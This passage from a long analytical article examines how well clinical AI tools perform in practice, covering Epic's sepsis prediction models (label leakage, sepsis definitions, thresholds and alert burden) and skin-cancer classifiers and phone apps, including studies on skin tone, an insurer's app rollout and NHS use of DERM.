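| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model's sensitivity was 33%, its specificity 83% and its PPV 12%. Staff would have had to check about eight patients to find one with sepsis, even if they checked each patient only once. An alert raised the probability that a patient had sepsis from 6.6% to 12.1%, and the absence of an alert lowered it only to 5.4%. Picking 6,971 hospitalisations at random would have caught 18% of the sepsis cases, so the model did better than chance but not by much.

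Doctors would have learned nothing new from many of the correct alerts. Of the 843 patients with sepsis whom the model flagged, 660 received antibiotics in good time anyway. An alert might have helped the other 183, but staff would have had to check 38 flagged patients to find each one.

Epic objected that the researchers had tested a hypothetical set-up without the tuning hospitals do before switching the model on. It said the threshold was low, which would suit a rapid response team that wants to check many patients, but that attending physicians and nurses would need a higher one. It also pointed to the 183 patients, whom the model "would likely have identified" and doctors might otherwise have missed.

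The point about the 183 patients is fair, since catching a few overlooked cases could justify a lot of checking. The argument about the threshold is weaker. Michigan's threshold was within Epic's recommended range and already missed two-thirds of sepsis cases. A higher one would have reduced false alarms but missed even more cases. Changing the threshold also would not change the AUC of 0.63, which measures performance across all thresholds.

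False alerts take up staff time and can also lead to alert fatigue, in which people who receive many false alarms tend to stop responding to the true ones. Kamran and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that a PPV of around 60%, five times the model's PPV at Michigan, might be a reasonable balance between this fatigue and better decisions.

### Which patients count as having sepsis

Singh said the two sides disagreed about what sepsis is and when it starts, and he didn't think Epic had made a mistake in its analysis. No single test can confirm sepsis the way a biopsy can confirm cancer, so researchers have to build the reference standard from hospital records.

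Epic had used billing codes to decide which patients had sepsis. Singh objected that departments and hospitals bill differently and that clinicians miss some cases. The Michigan team instead combined criteria from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and Medicare, which use signs of organ damage and inflammation as well as codes.

A model's measured sensitivity can depend on how sepsis cases are identified. Suppose 100 patients have sepsis, doctors recognise and bill for 80 of them, and a model flags 60 of those 80 but none of the other 20. Its sensitivity is 75% if cases are identified by billing codes, but 60% if they are identified by criteria that also find the 20 unrecognised patients.

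Epic had also defined sepsis as starting when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory tests. The start time determines which scores count as predictions. If a patient meets the clinical criteria at ten o'clock, the model's score crosses the threshold at eleven and a doctor orders antibiotics at noon, the alert is an hour early by Epic's definition but an hour late by the clinical criteria.

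Dutta and colleagues measured how much the definition of sepsis alone can change a model's score. They ran a silent trial of Epic's revised model, released in 2022, on 198,494 hospital encounters in the Mass General Brigham system around Boston. They scored the same predictions against three common definitions. Sepsis-3, the usual choice in research, requires a suspected infection and signs of organ damage. Medicare uses SEP-1 to judge hospitals, and the CDC uses the Adult Sepsis Event to track sepsis nationally.

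| Definition | Encounters counted as sepsis | AUC | PPV at a balanced threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | 5,832 (2.9%) | 0.89 | 11.4% |
| SEP-1 | 2,366 (1.2%) | 0.94 | 6.8% |
| Adult Sepsis Event | 3,881 (2.0%) | 0.85 | 5.9% |

A company could truthfully advertise an AUC of 0.94 or 0.85 for the same model on the same patients, depending on how it defined sepsis. The definition that gave the highest AUC did not give the highest positive predictive value, partly because the fewest patients met it.

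Clinical criteria partly share the problem with billing codes. In practice, researchers applying Sepsis-3 count an infection as suspected only if a clinician ordered a culture and gave antibiotics. Patients whose sepsis nobody treated therefore count as not having sepsis, although an early warning could help them most.

### Scores that reflect what doctors already suspect

A doctor who suspects sepsis often orders antibiotics before the results of a blood test for bacteria arrive. The original Epic model used antibiotic orders in the electronic record as one of its inputs, so its score could rise because a doctor already suspected sepsis. Researchers call this label leakage. It raises a model's accuracy on stored records, but doctors learn nothing new from an alert based on their own suspicion.

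Kamran and colleagues, also at the University of Michigan, tested for leakage in 77,582 hospitalisations from 2018 to 2020. They evaluated the original model three times, each time discarding more of its later predictions. In the strictest test, they kept only predictions from before the first sign that clinicians suspected sepsis. They defined that sign as an order for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a test for lactate, which builds up in the blood when tissues are short of oxygen.

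| Predictions counted | AUC | Sensitivity | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only before the first order suggesting suspicion | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

Sepsis occurred in 4.9% of the hospitalisations, so a PPV of 5% means that a patient with an alert was no more likely than any other patient to have sepsis. In the middle row, which resembles the 2021 validation, the model still got credit for some cases that doctors had already spotted. In 85% of the sepsis cases, clinicians had ordered one of the tests or treatments before the patient met the criteria.

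Differences in length of stay also raised the 0.87 in the first row. The researchers used each patient's highest score, and a longer stay gives the model more chances to produce a high one. Patients with sepsis stayed in hospital for a median of 268 hours, compared with 86 hours for the others.

Leakage explains only part of the fall in AUC from 0.62 to 0.47. Prediction is also harder for any model early in a stay, when the record holds less information. To separate the two causes, the researchers built a simple comparison model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits but no orders. Its AUC fell from 0.60 to 0.51 over the same step. If this drop of 0.09 reflects the harder task, the remaining 0.06 or so of the Epic model's 0.15 drop would come from its dependence on clinicians' actions. This split is rough because the two models differ in other ways.

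The strictest test may also be too strict, because almost half of the first orders were for lactate, which a doctor can order without seriously suspecting sepsis. An alert that arrived an hour after a lactate test might still have led to earlier antibiotics. But Kamran and colleagues cite a separate study in which using the model did not shorten the time to antibiotics, as one would expect from their result.

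The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* reports that Jenna Wiens, who led the research, suspected that some of the model's data "encodes, perhaps unintentionally, clinician suspicion". A model that relied on such data would score higher on an ordinary accuracy test using stored records. Only someone who knows when each piece of information entered the record, and what staff had done by then, can detect the problem.

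### Different hospitals and a pandemic

The model's accuracy also varied from one hospital to another. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a comparison of nine hospitals covering more than 800,000 patient encounters between 2020 and mid-2022. The model did worse in hospitals with higher rates of sepsis, multiple illnesses and cancer. The researchers suggested that sepsis is harder to distinguish from the other problems of very sick patients.

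The variables associated with sepsis also differ within a single hospital. *Service-Specific Heterogeneity in Sepsis Variable Significance and Machine Learning Model Performance* examined a hospital where a team of experts had confirmed each case of sepsis as it happened. In the emergency department, 95% of the clinical variables had a statistically significant association with sepsis, compared with 38% in intensive care. Lactate was the only variable consistently associated with sepsis across all nine services. Some of this variation may come from differences in patient numbers, because small associations are harder to detect in small groups. The results still give reason to doubt that one set of fixed weights can suit every ward.

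A hospital's patients can also change within weeks. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) counted the original model's alerts around each hospital's first case of COVID-19. The share of patients who set off an alert each day rose from 9% three weeks before that case to 21% three weeks after it. Daily alerts rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363, even though the number of patients fell by 35%, from 10,159 to 6,634.

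Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so the remaining patients were sicker on average. This could explain why a larger share of patients set off alerts, but not why the total number of alerts rose. The extra alerts must have come from new patients or from existing ones who were getting worse. The researchers did not measure the alerts' accuracy, and many may have identified seriously ill patients. But hospitals had designed their response to the alerts around bacterial sepsis, which antibiotics treat, and COVID-19 is a viral disease.

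In April 2020, the University of Michigan's hospital paused its sepsis alerts after nurses complained that there were too many. The hospital had admitted its first COVID-19 patient less than a month earlier.

### Epic's revised model

Epic's second version replaced the single weighted sum with gradient-boosted trees, a method that builds many small decision trees in sequence, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. Epic trained it on the Sepsis-3 definition, and each hospital system can retrain it on its own patients. By August 2025, 95 health care organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 organisations still used the original. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) report these figures in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. They tested the new version on 227,091 encounters in four health systems, all of which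 had retrained it locally.

To compare the systems fairly, the researchers set each one's threshold so that the model caught 60% of the sepsis cases it could score.

| Health system | Sepsis rate | AUC | Threshold needed | PPV | Sepsis cases with no usable score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 5.9% | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 30% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 7.1% | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 15% |
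| Emory Healthcare, Atlanta | 3.7% | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 10% |
| MetroHealth, Cleveland | 2.2% | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 20% |

The new version is clearly better. On the same patients, the original had an AUC of 0.65 to 0.84 and a PPV of 7% to 14%. The new version also kept its advantage in the test for leakage, with an AUC of 0.80 to 0.90 when Wong and colleagues counted only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture. Its correct warnings came a median of 1.4 to 7.1 hours before that first order, depending on the health system.

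The results at Mass General Brigham were less consistent on this point. Dutta and colleagues found that the AUC under the Sepsis-3 definition did not fall when they discarded scores from after the first order for blood cultures or antibiotics, but it fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when they discarded scores from after the first lactate order. Some of the model's accuracy may therefore come from patients whom doctors had already begun to investigate.

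In the table, MetroHealth had the highest AUC, but Oregon had a higher PPV because sepsis was about three times as common there. Hospitals also could not safely copy each other's thresholds. If Michigan raised its threshold from 14 to Emory's 37, the model would catch fewer than 60% of Michigan's cases.

The last column shows a problem similar to that of ungradable photographs in eye screening. Epic advises hospitals to ignore the new model's scores in the first hour if no complete blood count is available, because they are unreliable. The researchers left out patients who met the sepsis criteria during that hour without a blood count. Counting those patients as missed lowers the sensitivity at Michigan from 60% to about 42%. This drop may matter less than it appears, because many people who are septic on arrival are visibly very ill.

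Since the alerts were live in all four systems, they may also have influenced the labels. If an alert prompts a doctor to order a culture and antibiotics, those orders help the patient meet the Sepsis-3 definition, and the alert then counts as a correct prediction. Wong and colleagues acknowledge this risk but found that sepsis rates had stayed at their earlier levels. The silent trial at Mass General Brigham avoided the problem because staff never saw the scores. Its AUC of 0.89 for Sepsis-3 was within the same range.

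False alerts remain common with the new version. At the balanced threshold in the silent trial, it flagged 21% of encounters, and staff would have had to check about nine patients to find one with sepsis. The median warning time was 3.4 hours. Raising the threshold helped, but the positive predictive value never exceeded 50%.

These counts treat each hospital stay as one prediction, but staff see alerts one at a time. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues compared the two ways of counting in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026). They evaluated the new model, without local retraining, on 31,951 hospitalisations in the Tufts Medicine system near Boston. When they scored it once per hospitalisation, it had an AUC of 0.86 and raised six false alerts for every true one. Scoring it hour by hour on whether sepsis followed within eight hours gave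 an AUC of 0.62 and 24 false alerts for every true one.

The hourly method is harsher partly by design. It counts an alert as false if sepsis develops nine hours later, although a doctor might find that warning useful. It also gives no credit for warnings of sepsis that begins in the first two hours after admission, and it compares patients who have been in hospital for the same length of time. The usual method is too lenient, because it leaves out false alerts that occur well before the eight hours leading up to sepsis.

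Hospitals often mute further alerts for several hours after the first to limit the burden. Wong and colleagues recommend this, and in their simulation an eight-hour mute greatly reduced the number of alerts. But when Tuttle and colleagues simulated the same mute, the hourly AUC fell to 0.53, close to chance. They think an early false alert often muted the later, correct one. A hospital that mutes alerts would need to test the model with muting switched on.

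### Whether alerts save lives

None of these studies of the new version measured whether patients did better. Epic responded to the 2024 Michigan study by telling Becker's Hospital Review that several organisations had published evidence that the original model helped patients. One of them had reported 44% lower odds of death from sepsis in hospital after introducing alerts based on the model.

Dutta and colleagues consider that study highly prone to bias because it compared patients before and after the change and used billing codes to identify sepsis. A campaign against sepsis makes staff more alert to mild cases. Suppose a hospital used to record 100 sepsis patients a year, and 20 of them died. If it now also records 50 patients with milder sepsis, and one of them dies, its death rate falls from 20% to 14% even though no additional lives were saved.

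Better evidence exists for COMPOSER, a deep-learning model from the University of California San Diego that predicts sepsis up to four hours ahead. To reduce false alarms, its designers tried having it withhold a prediction when a patient's data differ too much from its training examples, perhaps because of a typing error or missing tests. It labels these cases "indeterminate" (Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues, 2021, *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say "I don't know"*).

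*Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) studied 6,217 patients with sepsis at two San Diego emergency departments before and after the prediction model, COMPOSER, went live. The alerts went to nurses, who each received fewer than two a month. In more than half of cases, the nurse chose the response "Will Notify MD Immediately". In the five months after the launch, 9.5% of patients with sepsis died in hospital. The researchers' statistical model projected 11.4% without COMPOSER, so they estimated that 22 more patients had survived.

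More than half of the estimated benefit depends on that projection. The actual death rate was 10.3% before the launch and fell by only 0.8 percentage points afterward. The rest of the benefit comes from a calculation that deaths would otherwise have risen. Such an adjustment can be right, since the period after the launch ran from December to April and winter patients may differ from those in the rest of the year. But the 95% confidence interval for the benefit, from 0.3 to 3.5 points, includes effects too small to matter much.

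The improvement in care was also small compared with the fall in deaths. The share of patients who received all the recommended tests and treatments on time rose by five percentage points, or about 58 people. To account for all 22 extra survivors, this care would have to have saved more than a third of those 58. Other patients may have benefited from earlier antibiotics without receiving everything on time, so the estimated fall in deaths is possible, but it looks high.

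After the launch, the two departments also recorded about 11% more sepsis patients per day, which could mean that staff were finding milder cases. But the patients' average degree of organ damage at the onset of sepsis had not changed. Deaths fell significantly at only one of the two hospitals. Boussina and colleagues acknowledge that a study without randomisation cannot show whether the alerts caused the improvement.

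The San Diego group has since added a large language model to the system. *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system* describes how the language model evaluates 19 possible diagnoses when COMPOSER's score is uncertain. These include conditions that resemble sepsis, such as heart failure and alcohol withdrawal.

TREWS, short for Targeted Real-time Early Warning System, reduces false alarms in another way. Its developers trained it to account for other illnesses that can look like sepsis, and the version used at one hospital sent an alert only after a sign of organ damage appeared. Waiting gives up some early warning but makes the alerts more often right. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* reports results from 469,419 encounters at five hospitals. TREWS raised an alert in about 7% of them and caught 82% of the sepsis cases. Clinicians clearly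 paid attention to the alerts, entering an evaluation for 89% of them, and 38% of the evaluated alerts were confirmed as sepsis. That 38% is not directly comparable with the Epic model's 12% at Michigan, because the two studies judged sepsis differently.

Boussina and colleagues also describe a study of TREWS in which the death rate among patients with sepsis was 3.3 percentage points lower when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours, after adjustment for how ill the patients were. All of these patients had an alert, so the study compared quick responses with slow ones and had no group treated without TREWS. Doctors may confirm alerts fastest for patients with typical symptoms, or on quiet shifts when everyone gets better care, and adjustment can account for these differences only if they are in the patients' records.

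There is little randomised evidence on sepsis models. Boussina and colleagues cite a trial of another machine-learning system in which fewer patients died and stays were shorter, but it had only 142 participants. They also cite a small randomised project at a single hospital, where patients whose care included alerts from the original Epic model spent more days alive and out of hospital over the following 28 days. The alerts went to the emergency department's pharmacists as well as its doctors.

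## Skin-photo classifiers and phone apps

Skin cancer can be confirmed more reliably than sepsis because a pathologist can examine a biopsy of the suspicious spot under a microscope. However, doctors rarely biopsy spots that look harmless, so a test set with biopsy-proven answers consists mostly of cases that already worried someone. To include ordinary cases, researchers have to accept a doctor's opinion as the right answer for many of them.

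### Early claims of dermatologist-level accuracy

Developers train a skin classifier on photographs of lesions, which are abnormal patches or growths. Each photograph has a label, which may be the name of a disease or just "benign" or "malignant". Some photographs are ordinary, and others are dermoscopic images, which doctors take through a lighted magnifying lens placed on the skin. Many developers use the public archive of the International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC), which contains mainly dermoscopic images of cancers and moles on light skin.

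In 2017 a team led by Andre Esteva claimed "dermatologist-level classification of skin cancer" in the title of a Nature study, and similar results followed. *Leveraging Artificial Intelligence to Improve the Diversity of Dermatological Skin Color Pathology* describes one comparison, in which a model and 145 dermatologists checked 100 photographs for melanoma, the most dangerous common skin cancer. At the same sensitivity of 89.4%, the model's specificity was 68.2% and the dermatologists' was 64.4%.

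That result covers one type of decision, tested on 100 pictures. In a clinic, a dermatologist can also touch the lesion, look at the rest of the skin and ask how long the spot has been there. The models also did much worse on unfamiliar images. According to *Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point*, the best algorithm in ISIC's 2019 competition had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on each disease) of 82.0% on familiar kinds of images. This fell to 58.8% on a set that better reflected the variety seen in clinics.

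### The Diverse Dermatology Images study

Until 2022, no public test set contained biopsy-proven cancers on dark skin. Daneshjou, Vodrahalli and colleagues built one from ten years of records at Stanford's clinics, where staff photograph every lesion before a biopsy, usually with a smartphone (*Disparities in Dermatology AI Performance on a Diverse, Curated Clinical Image Set*, 2022).

The team sorted patients by the Fitzpatrick scale, which runs from I (lightest skin) to VI (darkest). For each lesion on dark skin (types V and VI), they looked for a match on light skin (types I and II). Ideally, the match had the same diagnosis and came from a patient of the same sex and a similar age, photographed within the same three-year period. If they could not find such a match, they accepted a lesion from a similar category, which kept the proportion of cancers almost equal between the two groups.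 The finished set, Diverse Dermatology Images, has 656 photographs: 208 of light skin (49 cancers), 207 of dark skin (48 cancers) and 241 of skin in between, which the team did not match.

They then tested three models. ModelDerm was available online. The team trained DeepDerm on data similar to that of the 2017 Nature study, and HAM10000 on the public collection of the same name, which contains 10,015 dermoscopic images. Three dermatologists also judged every photograph as benign or malignant without seeing the biopsy results.

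| | AUC on original test data | AUC on the new set | Light skin | Dark skin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelDerm | 0.93–0.94 | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.55 |
| DeepDerm | 0.88 | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| HAM10000 | 0.92 | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.57 |
| Three dermatologists | – | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.62 |

DeepDerm did no better than chance on dark skin. At the thresholds the team took from each model's original data, DeepDerm caught 69% of cancers on light skin and 23% of those on dark skin. ModelDerm caught 41% and 12%. The HAM10000 model had the highest AUC of the three but caught only 6% of all the cancers, because its threshold was far too high for the new photographs, so it classified almost all of them as benign.

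The dermatologists also had trouble with the same images. Their majority vote caught 84% of the cancers on light skin and 40% of those on dark skin. Daneshjou and colleagues caution that this doesn't measure how well dermatologists do in practice, since these three had only a photograph to work from.

The team next fine-tuned DeepDerm and the HAM10000 model by continuing their training on part of the new set. They tested both models on photographs they had held back, and repeated the process with 20 random splits. DeepDerm's average AUC rose to 0.72 on light skin and 0.74 on dark skin, and the HAM10000 model's rose to 0.74 and 0.77. Both models now outperformed the three dermatologists on dark skin. Using DeepDerm's original data, the team had also tried three training methods designed to make models fairer, but none narrowed the gap between light and dark skin.

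Fine-tuning closed the performance gap between light and dark skin, but the two models still scored lower on the new set than on their original tests (0.88 and 0.92).

### Why the scores fell

Even on light skin, the three models' AUC fell by between 0.20 and 0.30, so the shortage of people with dark skin in their training data can't be the main reason for the overall drop.

Part of the gap between light and dark skin comes from differences in the types of cancer. Of the 49 cancers on light skin, 42 were common types such as melanoma or basal cell carcinoma, compared with 16 of the 48 on dark skin. The others on dark skin included rare types such as skin lymphomas, which were scarce or absent in the models' training data. The matching balanced the number of cancers in the two groups but not their rarity. Results for common diseases alone give a fairer comparison.

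| Common diseases only | Light skin | Dark skin |
|---|---|---|
| ModelDerm | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| DeepDerm | 0.64 | 0.55 |
| HAM10000 | 0.75 | 0.62 |
| Three dermatologists | 0.80 | 0.81 |

ModelDerm's gap disappears, while most of the gap remains for the other two models. ModelDerm's developers trained it on images of white and Asian patients, whereas the other two models were trained on images of mostly white patients, so the pattern fits the idea that more varied training data helps. The evidence is weak because the dark-skin figures now depend on 16 cancers, and ModelDerm's true AUC on dark skin could plausibly be anywhere from 0.57 to 0.82.

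Labels are another possible cause. Many developers have dermatologists label training photographs by eye. Using the votes of these three dermatologists, developers would have labeled 29 of the 48 cancers on dark skin as benign, compared with 8 of the 49 on light skin. A model trained on such labels would learn to miss the same cancers. Daneshjou and colleagues suggest that better labels may explain why the HAM10000 model had the best AUC of the three, since biopsies had confirmed every cancer in its training data. But it also had the widest gap between light and dark skin, so accurate labels alone did not prevent one.

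The dermatologists' errors on common diseases look more like a difference in threshold than in skill. They ranked lesions about equally well on light and dark skin, with almost the same AUC, but were less likely to call one malignant on dark skin. They caught 93% of the cancers on light skin and 62% of those on dark skin, and their specificity was 61% on light skin and 79% on dark skin.

The difficulty of the cases probably explains most of the remaining drop. Even on common diseases in light skin, the models scored 0.17 to 0.26 below their original results. Every lesion in the new set had looked worrying enough to biopsy, so few were easy to recognize as harmless. The type of image had also changed, most of all for the HAM10000 model, which was trained only on dermoscopic images but tested here on smartphone photographs.

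These differences also make the fine-tuning result hard to interpret. The extra training showed the models more dark skin, but also more rare cancers, ambiguous lesions and photographs from Stanford's phones, all with biopsy-proven labels. Any of these could have narrowed the gap. The final tests used photographs from the same clinics, so they don't show whether the improvement would carry over to another hospital. Each test split also had only about ten cancers on dark skin.

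### Newer models on hard cases and varied skin

In *Disease Burden over Skin Tone* (2026), Kunwor, Poudel and colleagues tried to separate the effect of skin tone from that of unfamiliar diseases. They compared four models: one trained on skin cancer, two trained on a broad range of skin diseases, and DINOv3, a general-purpose vision model trained on everyday pictures. They left each model unchanged and trained only a simple classifier on its output.

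The cancer model's balanced accuracy was 0.62 on familiar cancer images. It fell to 0.21 on a collection of mostly rashes, infections and other non-cancer conditions, where guessing among the seven categories would give 0.14. DINOv3, which had no dermatology training, scored 0.31, and the better of the two dermatology models scored 0.36. Training narrowly on cancer seems to have made the first model worse at recognising other conditions. On the Stanford photographs, scores for the best and worst skin-tone groups differed by 0.10 to 0.18, but the models did not consistently favour lighter or darker skin. The cancer model did worst on the lightest skin and DINOv3 on the darkest.

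Kunwor and colleagues conclude that the mix of diseases matters more than skin tone. Their results support the importance of disease mix better than they support the claim that skin tone matters less. The skin-tone test involved only classifying lesions as benign or malignant, so scores could range only from 0.5 (guessing) to 1, which makes a gap of 0.14 larger than it sounds. But each group had only 55 to 77 test photographs, and the best and worst scores among three small groups will differ by chance even if a model is equally accurate on all skin tones.

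In *Closing the AI generalisation gap by adjusting for dermatology condition distribution differences*, Rikhye, Loh and colleagues (2025) report similar evidence from testing a skin model on 2,500 cases from 22 clinics around San Francisco. According to Kunwor and colleagues, the model's errors varied more with the type of skin condition than with the patients' demographics.

Models have also improved on difficult cases. LaGrego (2026), in *Expert Dermatologists Outperform AI Foundation Models in Real-World Skin Cancer Diagnosis*, describes a test on 1,117 cases that deliberately included rare lesions and photographs of uneven quality. An early neural network chose the right diagnostic category out of nine in 56.7% of cases, and a recent model called PanDerm did so in 72.2%. The 652 doctors averaged 65.9%, and those with more than ten years' experience reached 74.2%. PanDerm was better than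 the doctors overall at telling benign lesions from malignant ones, with an AUC of 0.91 against 0.78, although the experts caught more of the cancers. A second version of PanDerm also received ordinary photographs and the patient's details, but this extra information, which would help a doctor, lowered its score to 66.3%.

### Whether AI advice narrows doctors' accuracy gaps

In *Deep learning-aided decision support for diagnosis of skin disease across skin tones*, Groh, Badri and colleagues (2024) tested whether a classifier that is equally accurate on all skin tones would even out doctors' own errors. In an online experiment, 389 dermatologists and 459 primary care doctors looked at photographs of diseases that inflame the skin or appear to, such as eczema, Lyme disease and a lymphoma that resembles a rash. They gave up to three possible diagnoses for each photograph, saw the AI's suggestion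 and could then change their answer.

Without AI help, dermatologists included the right disease among their three answers 38% of the time, and primary care doctors 19%. Across all participants, accuracy was four percentage points lower on dark skin than on light skin. The AI was right 47% of the time, with similar accuracy for every skin tone. Its advice raised the share of correct first answers on the eight main diseases from 27% to 36% for dermatologists and from 13% to 22% for primary care doctors.

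But the advice also widened the primary care doctors' gap between light and dark skin by five points. About a third of the photographs showed dark skin, so these figures imply that primary care doctors gained roughly 11 points on light skin and 6 on dark. The dermatologists' gap did not widen significantly. Groh and colleagues suggest that an AI suggestion prompts doctors to consider a disease they had not thought of, and that generalists know less about what they can rule out on dark skin. Testing the model alone would have missed this effect, since the model had no such gap.

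The order of the buttons on the screen also affected the dermatologists' accuracy with AI. Their accuracy was 12 points lower when the option to replace the first diagnosis with the AI's suggestion came last instead of first, a larger difference than the average benefit of the advice.

Unlike in a real consultation, doctors in the experiment judged each case from one photograph with no medical history, then learned the right answer. Groh and colleagues also chose the main diseases partly because dermatologists expected gaps in accuracy for them, so the size of the gaps may not apply to skin disease in general.

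### Apps tested by experts

Phone apps make the first assessment without a doctor. The user photographs a mole, and the app rates it as low or high risk and may advise seeing a doctor. Dermatology Times' *EADV Review Reveals Gaps in Safety, Privacy, and Validation for Dermatology Apps* (2026) reports that a European review counted 38 AI apps for detecting skin cancer, and that most dermatology apps had no clinical validation.

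Freeman, Dinnes and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithm based smartphone apps to assess risk of skin cancer in adults*, looked for every study of such apps' accuracy and found nine, covering six named apps. The largest study included 199 lesions. SkinVision, a Dutch app already on sale in Europe, had a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 78% for cancers and precancers. The test included only 35 such lesions, so the app's true sensitivity could have been anywhere from 63% to 92%.

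The reviewers' main criticism was that these studies did not test the apps as the public uses them. Clinicians took the photographs in all nine studies. Patients chose which lesions to photograph in only two, and clinicians chose them in at least five. One study left out lesions that were difficult to diagnose. Another excluded the 45% of lesions that the app could not evaluate, even with up to five attempts at each by staff. Someone photographing the back of their own leg at home in poor light would probably take worse pictures and might miss the mole that most needed checking.

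Freeman and colleagues concluded that people could not rely on the apps to detect every melanoma or other skin cancer, and that European certification did too little to protect the public. American regulators had fined the marketers of two apps, MelApp and Mole Detective, for deceptive claims about accuracy.

Later evidence gives little reason to relax that judgement. *Equity and Generalizability of Artificial Intelligence for Skin-Lesion Diagnosis* pooled 18 studies and found an AUC of about 0.88 overall, but substantially lower performance in community and smartphone settings. In December 2026, Euronews covered a new test under the headline *AI-powered apps often fail to detect skin cancer, study finds*. Apps can also flag too many lesions, as the title of *Over-Detection of Melanoma-Suspect Lesions by a CE-Certified Smartphone App* indicates.

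Photographs alone are not enough to test every app. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Applications on a Diverse Skin Image Set* compared several apps on 102 of the Stanford images, but had to leave out a popular one called Aysa because it asks users for their age and symptoms, which the image set does not include.

### What happened when an insurer gave away an app

In 2019 the Dutch health insurer CZ offered the SkinVision app free to 2.2 million adults, and about 1% of them used it successfully at least once. *An artificial intelligence based app for skin cancer detection* (Smak Gregoor, Sangers and colleagues, 2023) compared the insurance claims of 18,960 users over the following year with those of 56,880 similar customers who had not used it.

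| Share of people with a claim | App users | Non-users |
|---|---|---|
| Skin cancer or precancer | 6.0% | 4.6% |
| Benign growth or mole | 5.9% | 1.7% |

Per 1,000 people, about 14 more users than non-users had treatment for a cancer or precancer, and about 42 more had a claim for something benign. Family doctors performed 75 biopsies or removals per 1,000 users, compared with 34 per 1,000 non-users. Skin-related medical care cost €65 a year for each user and €43 for each non-user. The researchers estimated that each additional cancer or precancer found cost €2,567, including €1,843 for benign lesions. Some of the additional finds were precancers, such as actinic keratosis (a rough patch caused by sun damage), which are less important to catch early.

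The app's false alarms explain only part of the extra benign claims. Users whose lesions were all rated low risk still had twice the rate of benign claims of their matched non-users (3.5% against 1.7%), probably because people who download a skin cancer app are already worried about their skin. Someone who notices that a mole has changed may install the app, but would have gone to a doctor without it. Insurance records can be used to match people by age, sex and medical history, but they don't record who has just noticed a changing mole.

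App users also differ from the clinic patients in accuracy studies. A patient at a skin clinic usually has a lesion that a family doctor already thought suspicious. App users photograph spots that no doctor has screened, so fewer of them are cancer and a high-risk rating is more often wrong. The Dutch users made an average of 3.4 assessments each, so although the app rated 23.5% of assessments as high risk, 37% of users had at least one high-risk result. These figures come from a service in which dermatologists reviewed the photographs and downgraded a third of the high-risk ratings.

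Only a randomized trial could separate the app's effect from the worries of the people who chose to use it. The same Dutch group has now run one with nearly 20,000 members of one insurance plan. MDedge's *AI Skin Cancer Apps* reports that people given free access were no more likely than the others to have a skin cancer diagnosed within a year, but they were more likely to visit a doctor about a benign lesion. Marlies Wakkee, who led the trial, said the results surprised her team.

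The trial casts doubt on the app's apparent success in the earlier study and on the figure of €2,567, which depends on the app having caused the extra cancer diagnoses. But it doesn't rule out that the app finds some cancers. If only a fifth of the people with access used it, a gain of 1.4 percentage points among users would shrink to about 0.3 across the whole group, which a trial of this size could easily miss. In the earlier study, benign claims rose three times as much, so that increase would be easier to detect. A year is also too short to show whether earlier treatment prevents deaths.

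### AI in British skin cancer referrals

The National Health Service (NHS) in England uses skin AI at a later stage, after a family doctor has urgently referred a patient for suspected skin cancer. Only about 6% of these patients turn out to have it. In 2023–24, 120,000 of the more than 650,000 people referred did not get an answer within the 28-day target. NHS England's *AI based skin lesion analysis technology* describes the use of DERM, a system from the London company Skin Analytics. Staff photograph the lesion with a smartphone and a dermoscopic lens. If DERM labels it benign, the service can discharge the patient from the urgent pathway, with advice to watch for changes. A dermatologist reviews any lesion DERM labels as cancer or precancer.

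This arrangement avoids several problems of consumer apps. A doctor has chosen the lesion, trained staff take the picture and the patient is already due to receive care. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the NHS on new treatments and devices, reviewed the evidence and found a sensitivity of 97% for cancer and 95% for melanoma in the company's data from NHS services. In a direct comparison, DERM caught 94% of cancers and dermatologists working from photographs caught 97%, a difference that could be due to chance.

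Estimates of specificity vary much more. Two studies in working services put it at 70% to 73%, about the same as dermatologists working from photographs. Another study found 45%, compared with 77% for dermatologists who saw the patients in person. The company assumed 42% in its economic model. In addition, about a quarter of referred lesions are unsuitable for DERM because they are covered by hair or are on the palms, soles, nails or moist membranes such as the lips.

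Suppose doctors refer 1,000 people, 60 of whom have cancer. DERM cannot assess the lesions of 250 of them, and cancer is as common in that group as in the rest. Of the 750 people it can assess, 45 have cancer and 705 do not. At 97% sensitivity, DERM misses one or two of the 45 cancers. It clears about 300 people without cancer if its specificity is 42%, and about 515 if it is 73%. NHS England expects to discharge around 30% of cases, which matches the lower figure.

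The time saved also depends on whether a person checks the result. At two NHS trusts (local hospital organisations), doctors reviewed the lesions that DERM had marked for discharge and overturned 40% to 50% of those decisions. DERM missed few cancers there, so most of the overturned cases were probably harmless. Doctors' caution can use up much of the time the system is supposed to save.

DERM's evidence, like the early classifiers' training data, includes few people with dark skin. In two of its main studies, 0% and 1% of participants had black skin. The company's more recent data show no missed cancers on brown or black skin, but the numbers are small, partly because skin cancer is much rarer in these groups. People from Black and Asian backgrounds are also more likely to have lesions on the palms and soles, which DERM cannot assess.

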